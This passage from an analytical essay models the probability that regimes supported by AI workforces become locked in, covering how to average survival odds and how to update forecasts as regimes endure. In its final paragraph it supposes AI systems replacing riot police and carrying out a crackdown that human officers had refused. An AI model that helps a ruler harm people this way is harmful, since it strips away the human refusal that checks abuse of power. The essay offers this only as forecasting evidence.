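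A forecast needs to average the survival chances rather than the yearly risks, because averaging the risks hides the one case in twenty that produces nearly all the very long-lived regimes. With a 5% weight on the low-risk case, the average risk is 3.14% a year, close to 3.3%. A regime with a 3.14% yearly risk has a 0.17% chance of lasting 200 years, but averaging the survival chances gives the correct figure of about 4%.

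The table also assumes that the low risk applies from the start. If the AI workforce arrived only after ten years, the regime would first have to survive those years at the ordinary risk. Its chance of lasting a century would then be 6.6% instead of 7.8%, assuming the 5% is the chance that the workforce would work for a regime still in power when it arrived.

Watching which regimes survive is a slow way to learn whether any are locked in. If a regime initially given a 5% chance of lock-in is still in power ten years later, that estimate should rise only to about 7%, because most ordinary regimes also survive ten years. After 50 years in power it should be 21%, and after a century 58%.

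How a ruler's own forces respond to his orders would be more informative. Suppose a government replaces most of its riot police with AI systems, then carries out the kind of crackdown its officers had previously refused to carry out. If that has a 60% chance of happening on the lock-in view and a 10% chance on the historical one, a single case should raise the weight on the lock-in view from 5% to 24%. If the operation fails because technicians sabotage it or commanders quarrel over who controls the systems, that weight should fall, since people could still stop a crackdown.
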